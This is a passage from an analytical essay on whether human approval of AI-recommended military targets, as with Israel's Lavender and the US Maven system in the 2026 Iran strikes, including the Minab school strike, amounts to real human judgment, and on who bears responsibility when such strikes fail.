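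Abraham reported that early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). One officer, B., described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day. B. reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). Officers mainly checked whether the target was a man, which they could tell from a recording of the voice.

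On this account, the officers had some independent information. A voice could reveal that Lavender had listed a woman by mistake, but not that a man on the list was a civilian. Lack of time may not have been the main problem, because three dozen checks of 20 seconds take only 12 minutes. Unless other work filled the day, B. could have spent longer on each check, but the officers had apparently come to think that they didn't need to.

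Israel's military, the IDF, denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts at least partly compatible. The military was mostly describing its rules, and the officers were mostly describing what they did. If both were telling the truth, the software was exercising authority that the directive left to an analyst, which would be a full de facto transfer. But the officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that outsiders can't settle the matter without full access to the systems, though it says the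 evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

Other reports make the officers' account more plausible without confirming it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence office told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". None of these accounts says how many recommendations officers refused, so nobody can calculate how much influence the officers had.

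### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was much faster. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 targets after a month. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written for the Washington Institute by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives the same total after 38 days.

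The number of strikes in a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each approval. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers working in parallel would have had more than two hours for each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

Rudaw quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to prepare a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. At 40 hours a week, the analysts would have spent 52 to 104 hours on each target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about ten minutes for each. Palantir sells Maven, so the comparison also promotes its product, and it covers the preparation of targets, not the final decision to strike.

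DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Pentagon policy also requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One. The usual procedure involves far more people than the munition's single operator, including a specialist who matches weapons to targets and a lawyer who advises the commander, and any of them could in principle object.

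Whether reviewers had enough time to check the targets is in dispute. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In March, Chatham House had found it unclear how, and how much, American forces were using Maven in Iran.

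The main test case has become a first-day strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed to reporters that the United States was involved, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

Leaks from the inquiry differ on who was at fault. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a New York Times report that investigators had attributed the strike to human error, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied coordinates without updating them. A later account, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), relays American press reports that investigators found flawed intelligence, old imagery and excessive reliance on AI by the software's users. Analysts had classed the site as military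 years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 American analysts noticed the change but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at the regional command expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

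The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and other people didn't check for it because they thought a machine was doing so. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, thinks a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that establishes only that a person had formal authority. The independent information that would have changed the outcome existed but didn't reach the right people. It is not publicly known how long the reviewers had or whether they felt free to object.

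Minab is therefore an awkward example of transferring judgment to software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes, so the software did influence the choice. But if the leaks are right, nobody checked whether the building was still military, because the users left that to Maven, which did not do it.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), by contrast, describes a case in which software detected a vehicle that people had missed. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected the vehicle nearby and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. No public account covers what the commander saw and asked before ordering the attack, so it is unclear whether the commander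 relied on the software to identify the vehicle as well as to find it.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after Minab, the American command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the new checks draw on sources the first assessment did not use, such as recent satellite pictures. If they rely on the same database, they will repeat its mistakes.

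### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the operator nearest to an automated system who is blamed when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

An approval button makes it easy to blame the operator, because it records the operator's consent. If the munition destroys an ambulance, investigators will find that the operator had a label for the target, ten seconds to decide and the authority to refuse. Douer and Meyer describe a gap between role responsibility (the duties for which others hold a person accountable) and causal responsibility (how much the person actually contributed to the outcome). They warn that operators may face unjustified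 legal liability and may blame themselves for things they could hardly have prevented.

The crumple zone idea fits some accidents better than others. The safety driver in Uber's test car got little help from the software but could have watched the road, and the crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on their displays. Calling every blamed operator a crumple zone would excuse people who had real control and used it badly.

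Someone with little influence over a strike may still be responsible for an earlier choice. An officer who knows that the checks are worthless and keeps approving targets is in some ways like a driver who chose to drink before driving. How far the comparison holds depends on whether the officer could have complained or asked for other work.

A failure may also end with no one being blamed. In the Minab case, Palantir has denied responsibility for the data, the command has not named anyone, and dozens of people may have handled the target. Someone can serve as a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system, only if they can be identified as the person at the end of the chain, and a large staff may have no such person.

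### Commanders and filtered information

Those who defend human approval of targets can object that every commander relies on information that others have filtered. Staff officers discard most candidate targets before a general sees the list, and the general rarely looks at the raw intelligence. If relying on filtered information amounts to handing over the judgment, then generals were handing it over to their staff long before Maven.

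Much of this is right, and the four tests also apply when people filter the targets. A general who signs a list of 50 targets in 15 minutes has left the judgment to the staff. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis thinks the risk depends more on whether anyone checks the results afterwards than on whether a human or a machine decides.

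Still, a general can ask an analyst why a vehicle is on the list, and the analyst may remember having doubts about it. If software has done all the filtering, there may be no analyst to ask. Analysts also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while one program can make the same mistake in every recommendation. Feldstein warns that a flaw in the design of such systems can easily cause "outsized problems".

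So the objection refutes the view that only machines can take over a commander's judgment, but it doesn't show that approving a recommendation is the same as judging it.

### Judgment by designers and planners

Another objection is that judgment always stays with people, but shifts to those who choose the training data, set the threshold for a match, define the categories of target and decide how long a review should take. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, which is very critical of Israel, makes a similar argument. On this view, if officers spent 20 seconds on a target, people had accepted that this was enough.

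Firlej and Taeihagh call control direct when a person can, for example, override the machine's decision, and indirect when people have grounds to trust the machine's performance, mainly because of how they designed and tested it. By this distinction, if an operator scored low, humans would still have control, but it would have become less direct.

This is a good answer to the worry that the software has purposes of its own, but designers and planners judge only kinds of object, under conditions they expect. They can decide that military trucks are proper targets and that a 5 per cent rate of false alerts is acceptable, but not whether the truck in the field today is carrying wounded people. Unless the operator decides that, nobody does. The Minab leaks describe a gap of this kind, in which the command's staff expected the software to find old data and the company considered that its customer's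 job.

If planners make the real decision by choosing a target category, an area and a threshold, the arrangement is open delegation. Its defenders then have to show that those limits are strict enough and that a particular planner answers for them. The army can't truthfully cite the operator's approval as proof that a person chose the target.
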